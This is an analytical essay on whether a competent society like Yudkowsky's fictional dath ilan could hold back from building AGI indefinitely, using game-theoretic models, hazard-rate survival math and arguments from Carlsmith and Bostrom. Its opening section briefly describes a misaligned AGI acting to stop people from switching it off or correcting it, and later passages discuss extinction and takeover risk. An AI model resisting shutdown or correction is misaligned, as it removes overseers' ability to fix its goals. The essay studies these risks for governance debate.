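# Whether a Competent Civilization Could Refrain from Building AGI Indefinitely

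## What dath ilan does about AGI, and what the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that unaligned AGI would probably kill everyone, invented a fictional world called dath ilan, whose leaders learn of this danger and hold AGI back. The people of dath ilan are sane, well informed and unusually good at acting together. Whether such a society could refrain from building AGI indefinitely is partly a question about AGI and partly an older question about how much would still go wrong in a society if everyone in it were competent.

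The fear of misaligned AGI rests mostly on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a machine could be brilliant at engineering and still pursue something people would find worthless. Goodhart's Curse is the tendency of a strong optimiser to find cases where a stand-in for a goal differs from the goal itself. For example, a company that pays its call centre for short calls gets staff who hang up on customers. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong target would search much harder for such cases. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it, since either would leave the target unmet. If it succeeded, people would have no chance to try again. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, but Yudkowsky assumes the danger is real in dath ilan.

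### Where dath ilan comes from

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan in a Tumblr post on April Fools' Day 2014. Its narrator claims to be an average man from that world who found himself in Yudkowsky's body. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias*, a fan guide to invented worlds of this kind, people in the original dath ilan had solved all coordination problems and learned decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, in school. In a coordination problem, everyone would gain by acting together, but each person has a reason not to.

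Most of what readers know about dath ilan comes from later glowfic, a form of fiction that two or more people write together by posting in turn as their characters. Yudkowsky writes it under the name Iarwain. He and a co-author who goes by lintamande wrote *planecrash*, in which Keltham, a young man from dath ilan, arrives in a world of magic and gods. Other stories follow Thellim, a dath ilani matchmaker. One of them, *but hurting people is wrong*, is the only story set even partly inside dath ilan. Glowfic Wiki lists it as the work of Yudkowsky and the writer Alicorn. It is an early story, and the wiki's editors caution that some of its details may no longer hold. Readers learn everything else from the memories of travellers, who belong to the public from whom dath ilan's leaders hid AGI.

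The later dath ilan is also what glowfic writers call a medianverse, a world whose median inhabitant resembles its author. One reader took this to mean a median IQ of 143, which would put a person three standard deviations above the median at 188. The government also selects for intelligence and altruism by paying smart and altruistic people extra to have more children. It doesn't forbid anyone from having children, though Keltham is annoyed that it did not want to pay him to have them.

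### The secret decision

A few generations before Thellim's time, the highest of the Keepers called dath ilan's Nine Legislators to a secret meeting. Keepers specialize in information hazards, true information that can cause harm if it spreads, and the rest of society trusts them to hold knowledge that it goes without. Soon after that meeting, the highest Keeper and the Nine summoned the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly. With the Nine beside her, she told the Representatives that the universe had turned out harsher and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization, as dath ilani call their society, had to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

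She asked for the government to control, slow or halt several major technologies. Enforcing this would require electronic surveillance more pervasive than anybody had ever considered allowing. She also asked for roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, to appear to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project under maximum security.

She did not tell the Representatives why, so they had to decide on trust. She could in principle have explained the reasoning, but nobody had yet built the means to stop such information from spreading, and briefing 324 people would have added a noticeable risk.

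The highest Keeper then took her own life, in a way that ruled out the cryonic preservation (storage at very low temperature in the hope of later revival) that almost every dath ilani receives. Yudkowsky explains in the story that this should have had no effect, because a society that took proposals more seriously for such an act would end up with suicidal leaders. Sensible people would therefore ignore it, and a sensible leader would foresee that and not try. The Representatives adopted the measures anyway. One reader saw their decision as a breach of the reasoning that dath ilan teaches every child. Another replied that everyone trusted the sanity of Keepers so firmly that they found it easier to believe things were very bad than that a Keeper had lost her mind. Whichever reader is right, the 324 Representatives deferred to a specialist whose reasons they could not examine, rather than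 weighing the arguments about AGI themselves.

The public was told less than the Representatives were, and the fiction offers only outsiders' guesses about why. The narrator of the 2014 post remembers that nobody at home talked about nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence, a silence he finds conspicuous in retrospect. Computing stalled about ten years before he left, as he remembers it, and he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have made faster chips if "the serious people" had thought it wise. He also recalls a surprising amount of publicity for the theory of agents that can modify themselves. He guesses that the serious people wanted as many people as possible to examine the basic theory that their AI developers were using.

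When a reader asked what dath ilan's biggest problem was, Yudkowsky answered in persona that he assumed it was AGI, for much the same reasons. He added that his general education had included a lot about orthogonality and Goodhart's Curse, which his teachers had presented as topics about hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction. In a later story, a character admits he has no idea why the Keepers bid in public markets against teaching children more computer science. These recollections fit the scene with the Representatives, but they are inferences by people who never saw the secret project.

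Yudkowsky is more direct outside the fiction. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation with anonymous participants, he recalls writing about a world so well coordinated that it shut down all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base. He then adds that Earth "was never going to go down that route".

Less is known about the Great Screen, dath ilan's removal of its own past from public knowledge. It is a later addition, absent from Yudkowsky's posts outside glowfic, and Glowfic Wiki records only that dath ilan screened off its history at great expense and keeps the reasons secret. Keltham wonders at one point whether the Screen hides the existence of gods. Even if it doesn't, he cannot explain why he never came across any standard speculation about hypothetical superagents, which plenty of people should have thought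 of. Some readers take this as a hint that the Screen exists to delay AI by destroying common knowledge about it while the secret laboratories work on alignment.

One difficulty with that reading is that the Great Screen hides far more history than concealing AGI would require. The clearest statement of this objection is in Brennan's *dark ilan*, a work of fan fiction with no authority over the canon. Its character Vellam, a former cheese inspector, worked out the AGI secret by himself and now lives in the secret laboratory. A Keeper tells him that the real hazard is people knowing how quickly computers improve, because they could then see how near AGI is. Vellam answers that the faster computers improved, the less history anyone would have to hide. Hiding the century or two before the first computer would be enough, and nobody would need to conceal whether fire came before agriculture. When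 the Keeper brings up engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, Vellam points out that neither is as old as writing. His dath ilan also openly uses machine learning in self-driving cars and market trading, which is a much bigger clue. In the story, one in ten of the laboratory's residents discovered the secret unaided, but Brennan invented that figure and the argument does not depend on it.

### The 97 percent estimate

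About a hundred dath ilani a year die beyond recovery. Everyone else goes into cryonic preservation, which also makes a long wait for AGI easier to bear. In the story, Keltham reports that prediction markets put the chance that the preserved will eventually live again at 97 percent. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so prices act as probability estimates. The markets on this question carry a flag showing that Keepers may trade in them, and Keltham supposes that the price reflects something the Keepers could do if they had to and that nobody else knows about.

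He finds the number absurdly high for a claim about the far future. At 97 percent confidence, the Keepers should be able to make thirty unrelated predictions of that sort and expect only about one to fail. The 97 percent is also the probability of the final outcome, so it already allows for the chance that the technique does not work, that Civilization collapses first, or that somebody fails to keep the bodies safe.

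A fan who collected the passages about AGI concluded that dath ilan must have a better than 97 percent chance of solving alignment, and reports that Yudkowsky confirmed the inference in a private message. It does need a premise. Write A for success at alignment and R for revival. Then

P(R) = P(R | A) × P(A) + P(R | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose no one can be revived without alignment, either because a misaligned AGI kills everyone or because only an AGI can repair a preserved brain. The second term is then zero, and P(A) is at least 0.97.

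Readers disputed the premise, arguing that a careful society might never solve alignment, never build an unaligned AGI, and bring back its dead by slower means. One reader said the market price is compatible with a chance of under 1 percent that dath ilan ever solves alignment.

This objection requires great confidence that the dead could be revived without an aligned AGI. Suppose revival is certain if alignment succeeds and has probability r if alignment fails. If the overall probability of revival is 0.97, the probability that alignment succeeds is P(A) = (0.97 − r) / (1 − r). This is 0.94 when r is 0.5 and 0.70 when r is 0.9. For P(A) to fall below 0.01, r has to be almost 0.97, which means patient science without an aligned AGI would have to be nearly certain to revive the dead. Another reader doubted that anyone could be so confident, given the complexity of the brain, without counting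 on some strong form of AI. The objectors are right that the price does not entail success at alignment. But they need an optimistic view of medicine to put P(A) far below the price, and Yudkowsky's reported answer suggests that he does not share that view.

The choice of reading matters for restraint. If Yudkowsky's reading is right, generations of alignment research can succeed only if nobody builds a misaligned AGI in the meantime, so the chance that restraint lasts long enough must also be at least 97 percent. The price is then close to a forecast that dath ilan will end its restraint by building an AGI that the Keepers have judged safe. If the objectors are right, the price is compatible with dath ilan never building AGI.

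Another complaint was that 97 percent is too high. Many things can go wrong in a civilization over centuries, and their combined probability would have to be only 3 percent. If there were a thousand threats, each could have an average chance of only about 0.003 percent. Others found 97 percent reasonable for a world that monitors its supervolcanoes and has few ways to destroy itself by accident. Nobody can settle this from the text, because the author picked the number.

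### Three questions in one

In the dath ilan canon, a few hundred officials chose not to build AGI, most of them without hearing the reasons. The public does not know there was a choice. Surveillance helps enforce the policy, while a large share of the world's best minds works in secret to make AGI safe enough to build. Dath ilan therefore does not show that a sane society simply chooses not to build AGI, though people sometimes cite it that way.

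Restraint means deliberately not building AGI although the society could build it or learn how. People who have never had the idea of AGI are not exercising restraint, so dath ilan's leaders are exercising it but ordinary dath ilani are not. Restraint is indefinite if it has no end date, whether it is meant to last until a condition is met or forever. Dath ilan's is meant to last until alignment is solved. A society waiting for a solution has a reason to fund research, and it will one day have to decide whether alignment has been solved, perhaps under pressure to say yes. Renouncing AGI forever avoids that decision but requires holding out for as long as there are people.

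Restraint is stable if it can persist through shocks, dissent and attempted breaches without luck. A long record is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a society that has never faced a serious attempt to break its rule may just have been fortunate. Civilizational competence is a society's ability to form accurate shared beliefs and act on them together. Dath ilan is an awkward example because its people share a belief about whom to trust on AGI, but no belief about AGI itself. Secrecy also leaves them no way to check whether that trust is justified on the subject that matters most.

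With these terms in hand, the question divides into three.

Yudkowsky says that the best-informed members of such a society would choose restraint. He does not say what the public would choose if it knew, and the Keepers' secrecy suggests that they do not want to learn the answer.

In the story, the restraint has held for a few generations. Whether it could hold for many more depends on how long alignment takes and on how many people come to want AGI sooner or to think they have already made it safe. A dath ilani upbringing does not guarantee caution. In *the meeting of their minds*, a later part of *planecrash*, Keltham pursues a plan that he knows may destroy an entire creation.

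Of the three questions, whether competence alone would explain the result is the hardest to answer from the fiction, because Yudkowsky gave dath ilan many advantages at once. Its people are very clever, public money has encouraged altruists to have children, and a single world government controls who makes powerful computers. The fan who collected the AGI passages suspected that dath ilan's likely success owes more to coordination than to research ability. Another reader agreed that Earth did not lack intelligence, and pointed to incentives, which reward building AI recklessly more than building it carefully and influence clever people as much as anyone.

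A commenter on another discussion took this further, using drug approval as an example. If the regulator's staff were more intelligent, they would catch more errors in applications. But if the drug companies' staff were more intelligent too, they would make fewer obvious errors and hide the rest better, so patients would be no better off. Others replied that people who understood such traps would avoid most or all of them. The disagreement is over whether understanding a bad equilibrium is enough to leave it. On Earth it often is not, because whoever leaves first ends up worse off.

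One reader remarked that dath ilan felt less like a world of good economists than like a world in which everyone agreed with Yudkowsky. If its people share his values and his estimate of the danger, some of the restraint credited to their competence may come from that agreement instead. Two equally competent people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for, say, an early cure for ageing.

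### Can fiction count as evidence?

An author can make any policy succeed in fiction. Yudkowsky has warned against generalising from fictional evidence, and one reader reminded others of this when they began to analyse the market prices in his fiction. Another compared dath ilan to Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a perfect revolution requires living on the Moon and finding a sentient computer. When Yudkowsky took questions about dath ilan on Facebook, a frustrated reader noted how often the reply to "how do you avoid this problem?" was, in effect, "we are good at coordination, so it does not arise".

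Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he writes "rational fiction", in which most events are what he thinks would really happen given the premise. That is a fair account of the genre, but it makes the stories evidence only of what he believes. The policy's success in the story, including the 97 percent figure, should therefore carry almost no weight in judging whether restraint would work anywhere else.

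The stories are more useful as a thought experiment. An engineer can test whether friction explains a machine's poor performance by calculating how it would run without any, and dath ilan does something similar with incompetence. Its author, Yudkowsky, filled the world with people as capable as himself and trained them from childhood in decision theory. He could have imagined that this public learned about AGI, understood the danger and left it alone. Instead, he gave them surveillance, secrecy, a halt in computing and a hidden base. Despite his great faith in competence, he evidently did not think it would be enough once knowledge of AGI spread. Anyone who rejects his judgement has to say which of these safeguards dath ilan could drop, and why.

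One reader objected that the dath ilan thought experiment is inconsistent, because a civilization cannot have both a culture of transparency that repairs its own faults and a secret conspiracy to suppress technology. In a free market the company with the fastest computers drives out the others, so progress in chips stops only if everyone agrees to stop it, and an agreement that wide is hard to miss. The best reply was that the average person on Earth has never heard of many world-shaking ideas that specialists discuss quietly, and that where intellectuals understood the need for silence, even people on the fringes would go quiet. This is plausible for ideas but less convincing for chips, because a manufacturer can want a faster chip without any theory of AGI, and whoever tells the whole industry to stop has to give it some reason.

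## The case that a competent society would hold back

Companies and governments on Earth build more powerful AI partly because they expect others to build it if they stop. Optimists about restraint can argue that many of them might prefer that everyone slow down. If so, the race is a failure of competence, and people who were good at acting together would end it without making anyone give up something they wanted. The argument fails if companies and governments would want to keep building even if everyone else stopped.

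### How people get stuck

Yudkowsky has written a book about traps of this kind, which he calls inadequate equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Some Nash equilibria are worse for everybody than others the same people could have reached. One of his examples is Craigslist, a classified advertising site where users cannot rate each other. A new site with ratings might suit everyone better, but the first buyers to switch would find no sellers there, and the first sellers would find no buyers. So everyone stays, and an outsider would be wrong to conclude that they like Craigslist best.

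Yudkowsky gives two other reasons why bad outcomes persist. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain little from making it well, and sometimes they cannot tell which advisers to believe. All three problems plausibly affect AGI. A company that built it would keep much of the profit, while any disaster would harm everyone. A minister who hears that AGI could kill everyone also hears hundreds of other urgent warnings. A company that stops alone may lose its staff and investors to competitors.

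Yudkowsky invents a visitor from a better-run world to show what a cure would look like. The visitor explains that a joint action succeeds only if most people trust the institution proposing it and know that others trust it too. That world also has something like Kickstarter for public decisions, where people promise to act only if enough others promise the same, so nobody has to go first. For AGI, the equivalent would be a pledge to stop developing it, which would take effect once every serious competitor had signed.

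Yudkowsky doesn't expect competence to fix everything. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He isn't surprised when people fail to cooperate there without enforcement, because cooperation is not a stable state. He reserves "inadequate" for cases where a better stable state exists and people haven't reached it. Whether the race for AGI is one of those cases depends on the incentives.

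### Competition, and a world without it

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the pressure on groups that hold back alone in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He answered the old saying in the history of technology that technology merely opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group can ignore an invention for a while, but if another group adopts it and gains an advantage, the first must eventually follow or lose its resources.

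Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the technology. This arrangement lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and showed what their cannon could do. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and Japan set out to learn everything it could from the West. In *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, the historian Henry Smith calls it a mythology that Perry opened an isolated country, so the real history was less simple. But Dafoe's argument depends only on the more modest claim that Japan could keep to its choice as long as stronger powers left it alone.

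PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, also reports statistical evidence that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and that shifts in power come before shifts in adoption. This evidence concerns technology in general, though, and governments may behave differently towards an invention that could kill them.

If competition forces people to build AGI, they might refrain once it ended. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic republic, and its inhabitants could have very different aims. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom lists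 dangerous arms races first among those worth solving. Dath ilan's world government comes close to his description.

It matters when a singleton forms, because Bostrom also notes that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI could become one by using that lead to stop others from catching up. Until a singleton exists, the chance to become one is one reason to race. A singleton also has no rivals to learn from or to replace it if it governs badly. If a world government wrongly decided that AGI was safe, no other state would be holding back.

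### When holding back pays

A simple model shows when two blocs would be stuck in a race. A bloc that builds AGI gains G if it goes well and loses D if it goes badly, which happens with probability p. If nobody builds AGI, both blocs get 0. A bloc that builds while the other abstains can expect

(1 − p)G − pD,

which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as success is good, so that G = 1 and D = 9, the line is at 10 percent. A bloc that puts the risk above 10 percent will not want to build AGI even when it has no competitor.

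Suppose that one bloc builds, that a disaster would hit both blocs whoever caused it, and that neither bloc gains anything from the other's success. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first and the risk stays at p. The other bloc then expects −9p if it abstains and (1 − p)/2 − 9p if it races. Racing is better by (1 − p)/2 because the danger is the same either way and racing gives the bloc some chance of winning.

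Here are one bloc's expected payoffs at three levels of risk:

| Risk p | Neither builds | It builds alone | Both build | Only the other builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.40 | −1.80 | Stag hunt |
| 8% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.26 | −0.72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.27 | Deadlock |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone catches nothing and would have done better to hunt hares. Hunting the stag together is stable, and so is hunting hares separately. At a risk of 20 percent, AGI has the same structure. Each bloc wants to abstain if the other abstains and to race if the other races, and both are better off when neither builds. Mutual racing is the kind of trap Yudkowsky calls inadequate, and competent people ought to escape it.

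How much assurance the blocs need depends on the risk, p. If p is 20 percent, a bloc should abstain if it is at least 29 percent confident that the other will. It needs to be 69 percent confident if p is 12 percent, but only 6 percent confident if p is 50 percent. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which uses the stag hunt to discuss how cooperation evolves, describes mutual defection as the less risky outcome. With these payoffs, that is true only when p is below one in seven. Above that, a bloc that considers the other equally likely to build or abstain should abstain. So if both blocs believe that AGI is very dangerous, and each knows that the other believes it, they need little additional trust in each other to abstain.

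Fear of what the winner would do makes trust harder. Suppose each bloc expects a victorious rival to conquer it, and considers that loss as large as the gain from winning. At a risk of 20 percent, each bloc then has to be 44 percent confident that the other will abstain, instead of 29 percent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could make a preventive attack on itself less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If credible, this assurance would also reduce the other side's need to win.

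At 8 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both blocs agree on the risk and each is certain that the other will abstain, each still gains 0.20 by building, so something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 0.20 for building would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 0.46 would make abstaining better whatever the other bloc did. A singleton that cared equally about both blocs would need no penalty, because it would weigh the damage to both against the winner's gain and hold back whenever p was above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent. If it could give both blocs the full benefit of success, that threshold would return to 10 percent.

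Below 5.3 percent, the two blocs would rather both race than both abstain, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Coordination would not stop these blocs from building AGI, because both want to build it.

The percentages depend on the values chosen for G and D, but the pattern appears in other models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players who take the unsafe route risk only their own winnings. Two players can expect 59 each if both play safe, or 68 each if both play unsafe and avoid disaster. Both can therefore expect to win more by playing safe once the total risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. Even then, the unsafe move earns more in any single round.

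### Carlsmith on the incentives

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI systems, models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in a 2026 essay that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The essay is about capability restraint, which means slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI so that safety research can catch up.

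He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. One of them believes the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its competitor does. If the competitor is going to rush, the country should rush too, because that lowers the risk and it would prefer to lead the world that survives. But if neither rushes, the eventual risk is only 10 percent. Rushing against a patient competitor would therefore add 40 percentage points to the risk, and a better position among the survivors may not be worth that. If the country values leading the world at 1 and extinction at 0, it should wait when its competitor does, as long as it values a shared world at more than 0.56.

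Sometimes abstaining is better even when the other side races. Carlsmith points out that a second project can add danger if the two might fail for different reasons. In the model above, if the other bloc's project carries a 20 percent risk and joining would raise the total risk by more than about 4 percentage points, a bloc should stay out whatever the other does, which makes mutual abstention the only equilibrium.

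Carlsmith argues that people should not assume the worst, because in a stag hunt a country that is sure its rival will defect will do the same, confirming the rival's suspicions. He doesn't claim that the real incentives favour slowing down without enforcement. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 AI Impacts essay by Katja Grace on which he draws, pokes fun at people who think they might build a machine that remakes the world as a paradise, but who would consider it delusional to try to coordinate with many other people.

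He also asks what an ideally coordinated civilization would do if it could pause and resume without side effects. Waiting would still do harm, since about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. In dath ilan, where preserved people supposedly have a 97 percent chance of living again, preservation would cut an individual's yearly risk of permanent death from 0.75 percent to about 0.02 percent, so it could be worthwhile to wait much longer.

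Carlsmith expects a wise civilization to delay building superintelligence for years while learning how to make it safe. He believes deciding never to build it would be a serious mistake. His essay supports holding back until a condition is met, as dath ilan's leaders do, but not holding back forever.

### Agreements that last

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when the players expect to meet again. Under the folk theorem in game theory, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if the players meet repeatedly with no known last meeting and care enough about the future. The outcome must also give each player more than the others could limit them to.

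For example, suppose two blocs decide every year whether to respect a limit on large computing projects. Each gets 2 if both respect it and 1 if both break it. A bloc that breaks it alone gets 3, while the other gets 0. In any single year, breaking the limit pays. But suppose each bloc promises to respect the limit until it catches the other cheating, and to ignore it from then on. If each bloc values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, and it takes k years to catch a cheat, then cheating does not pay as long as

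δᵏ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

δ has to be at least 0.5 if inspectors need one year, 0.87 if they need five, and 0.93 if they need ten. Governments that expect to lose power soon, or expect the agreement to collapse anyway, may not value the future that highly.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. If each bloc expects the other to break the limit every year, breaking it every year is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their expectations and institutions, and competence should help with both. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour each other. If enough people followed it and could monitor one another, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join, and the code could eventually coordinate the whole world without a government.

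The theorem assumes that a defector can be punished in later rounds, but a bloc that finishes building AGI may destroy its victims or become too powerful to punish. An agreement therefore has to cover the steps that lead to AGI, and inspectors have to find a secret project before it succeeds.

Carlsmith thinks monitoring computing hardware is feasible, at least for a while, because a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are expensive and hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during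 a pause, but AI systems that automate research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, that nobody was building dangerous AI.

Rivals would also have trouble agreeing on when to resume. Within one country, an independent regulator could examine a company's safety evidence without revealing its methods to competitors. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak. Dath ilan avoids this by having one government and one secret project, but the people who run that project could become extraordinarily powerful. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his main worries about restraint.

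### After the race between blocs

If competing governments are the only obstacle to holding back, a competent world government removes it. Individuals are different, because they may have more to gain from AGI. Someone whose child is dying might think that a cure would be as good as a disaster would be bad. For that person, building AGI stops being worthwhile at a 50 percent risk of disaster instead of 10 percent. Two people who agree that the risk is 30 percent could therefore make opposite choices.

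People who think the risk is small are harder to persuade to hold back. Carlsmith describes an actor who does not believe in the danger and would rush ahead whatever others did. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because such an actor would not want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. Promises from others cannot help, since the actor is not building out of fear of them.

A few such people can also undermine everyone else's confidence. Suppose 150 other groups could build AGI, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of abstaining. The chance that all of them abstain is only 22 percent. A cautious group that put the risk at 20 percent needed to be 29 percent confident that all the others would abstain before it would hold back, so it might start building too. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most overoptimistic of many well-meaning people decides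 for all of them.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, which would surely include a secretly built AGI. It could stop secret builders by definition, so a world government that cannot find a hidden laboratory is not a singleton, however competent its citizens are. To become one it would need surveillance, and Carlsmith finds the amount required to rule out secret research on algorithms "extremely scary". He is more hopeful about ordinary law. Governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a serious effort to enforce such laws deters most people. The temptation to break a ban on AI would be stronger, though, and a single group that succeeded in building AGI might be enough to defeat the ban.

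The other answer is that competent people would not disagree so much about the risk. If AGI is dangerous, and they share their evidence and reason well, few of them should conclude that it is safe. But people can only share evidence about a danger they know of, and the Keepers have hidden this one. A dath ilani who thought of AGI independently would have to estimate the risk without seeing the Keepers' research or knowing that anyone else had chosen to hold back. If they estimated it at 3 percent, building AGI would look like a good idea.

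## The case that restraint can only buy time

A world government that has kept everyone from building AGI this year has to do it again next year, and the job gets harder as chips and algorithms improve. Some people conclude that even a competent society cannot expect to hold back forever, so it should use the time to learn how to build an aligned AGI or find some other lasting solution.

### Yudkowsky's deadline

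Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

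Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since roughly estimated the delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

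A cautious developer cannot remove the deadline by building only weak, safe AI, because others will later build something stronger. Yudkowsky therefore thought that whoever first had an aligned AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large task that keeps anyone else from building an unaligned one. Dath ilan's government tries to prevent unaligned AGI through surveillance and control over who makes powerful computers. If Yudkowsky is right, it will have to keep doing this until it has an aligned AGI.

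Yudkowsky thought extra time would help. He wrote that alignment is not impossible in principle and that, with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. But restraint would give them the years without the retries. However long people study the problem, they will still have to switch on the first AGI capable of killing everyone without having tested one. Yudkowsky believed that either a deadline or having only one try would, on its own, put humanity in terrible danger.

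In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. His TIME essay that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he later told the New York Times that he would call his 2025 book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down.

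This does not contradict *AGI Ruin*, as long as the halt is broad enough. The 2022 list made an exception for a complete stop to progress in hardware and software. A ban on large training runs would not qualify without further measures, since better algorithms would let people get the same results from smaller runs. But the agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as computing, and its preamble closely matches that of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the book's website. Yudkowsky's mood has changed more than his argument. He once said that Earth was never going to follow dath ilan's route, but in 2023 he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when he heard that outsiders first reacted to the danger by suggesting not building AGI.

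His moratorium is indefinite in that it has no fixed end date. The draft treaty forbids superintelligence "under present conditions", so the restraint would last until a condition is met, not forever.

### How long restraint can last

The hazard rate is the chance per year that restraint fails, given that it has held so far. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance that restraint lasts at least T years is

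S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the total after 1,000 years is 1, and the chance that restraint has lasted is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. Any constant hazard, however small, brings that chance towards zero over time. Restraint has some chance of lasting forever only if the hazard falls quickly enough for the total to stay finite.

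| Hazard rate per year | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 200 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 61% | 14% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 82% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | 64% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1%, falling to a half after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on | 96% | 90% | 79% | 0 |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 96% | 90% | 87% | 87% |

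In the last two cases, restraint is equally likely to survive for 200 years, but in one it must eventually fail and in the other it probably never does. After two centuries of success, people would therefore have almost no evidence about which of the two cases they were in. The doubling case is closest to what Yudkowsky feared. The hazard starts at the same 0.1 percent, but restraint has less than an even chance of lasting 57 years. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent, restraint would have an even chance of lasting 693 years.

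A society that only needs to delay AGI can tolerate some yearly chance that restraint fails, though perhaps not much. For a 97 percent chance of holding back for 200 years, that yearly chance must average at most about 1 in 6,600. The requirement is stricter if the 97 percent must also cover the risk that the AGI it finally builds is misaligned, as it does on Yudkowsky's reading of dath ilan's markets. If that risk is 1.5 percent, for example, the yearly chance of failure must average at most about 1 in 13,000.

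### Waiting and crossing

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, a civilization confined to one planet runs some risk from asteroids every century. A step risk comes from a transition and is incurred once, as when crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

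Holding back from AGI exposes a society to state risk, because each year brings another chance that the restraint fails. Building AGI is a step. If p(T) is the risk that an AGI built after T years of research turns out to be misaligned, and a failure of restraint before then is always fatal, the chance of coming through safely is

S(T) × (1 − p(T)).

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as research reduces the step risk by more than the year adds in state risk. More exactly, the society should wait while the yearly fall in p, divided by 1 − p, is greater than h.

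Suppose building AGI today would carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and research halves that risk every 25 years. If waiting carries a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best time to build is in about 96 years, which gives an 88 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the best time is in 23 years, and the chance falls to 58 percent. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every decade, the best time is in about 30 years, and the chance is 71 percent.

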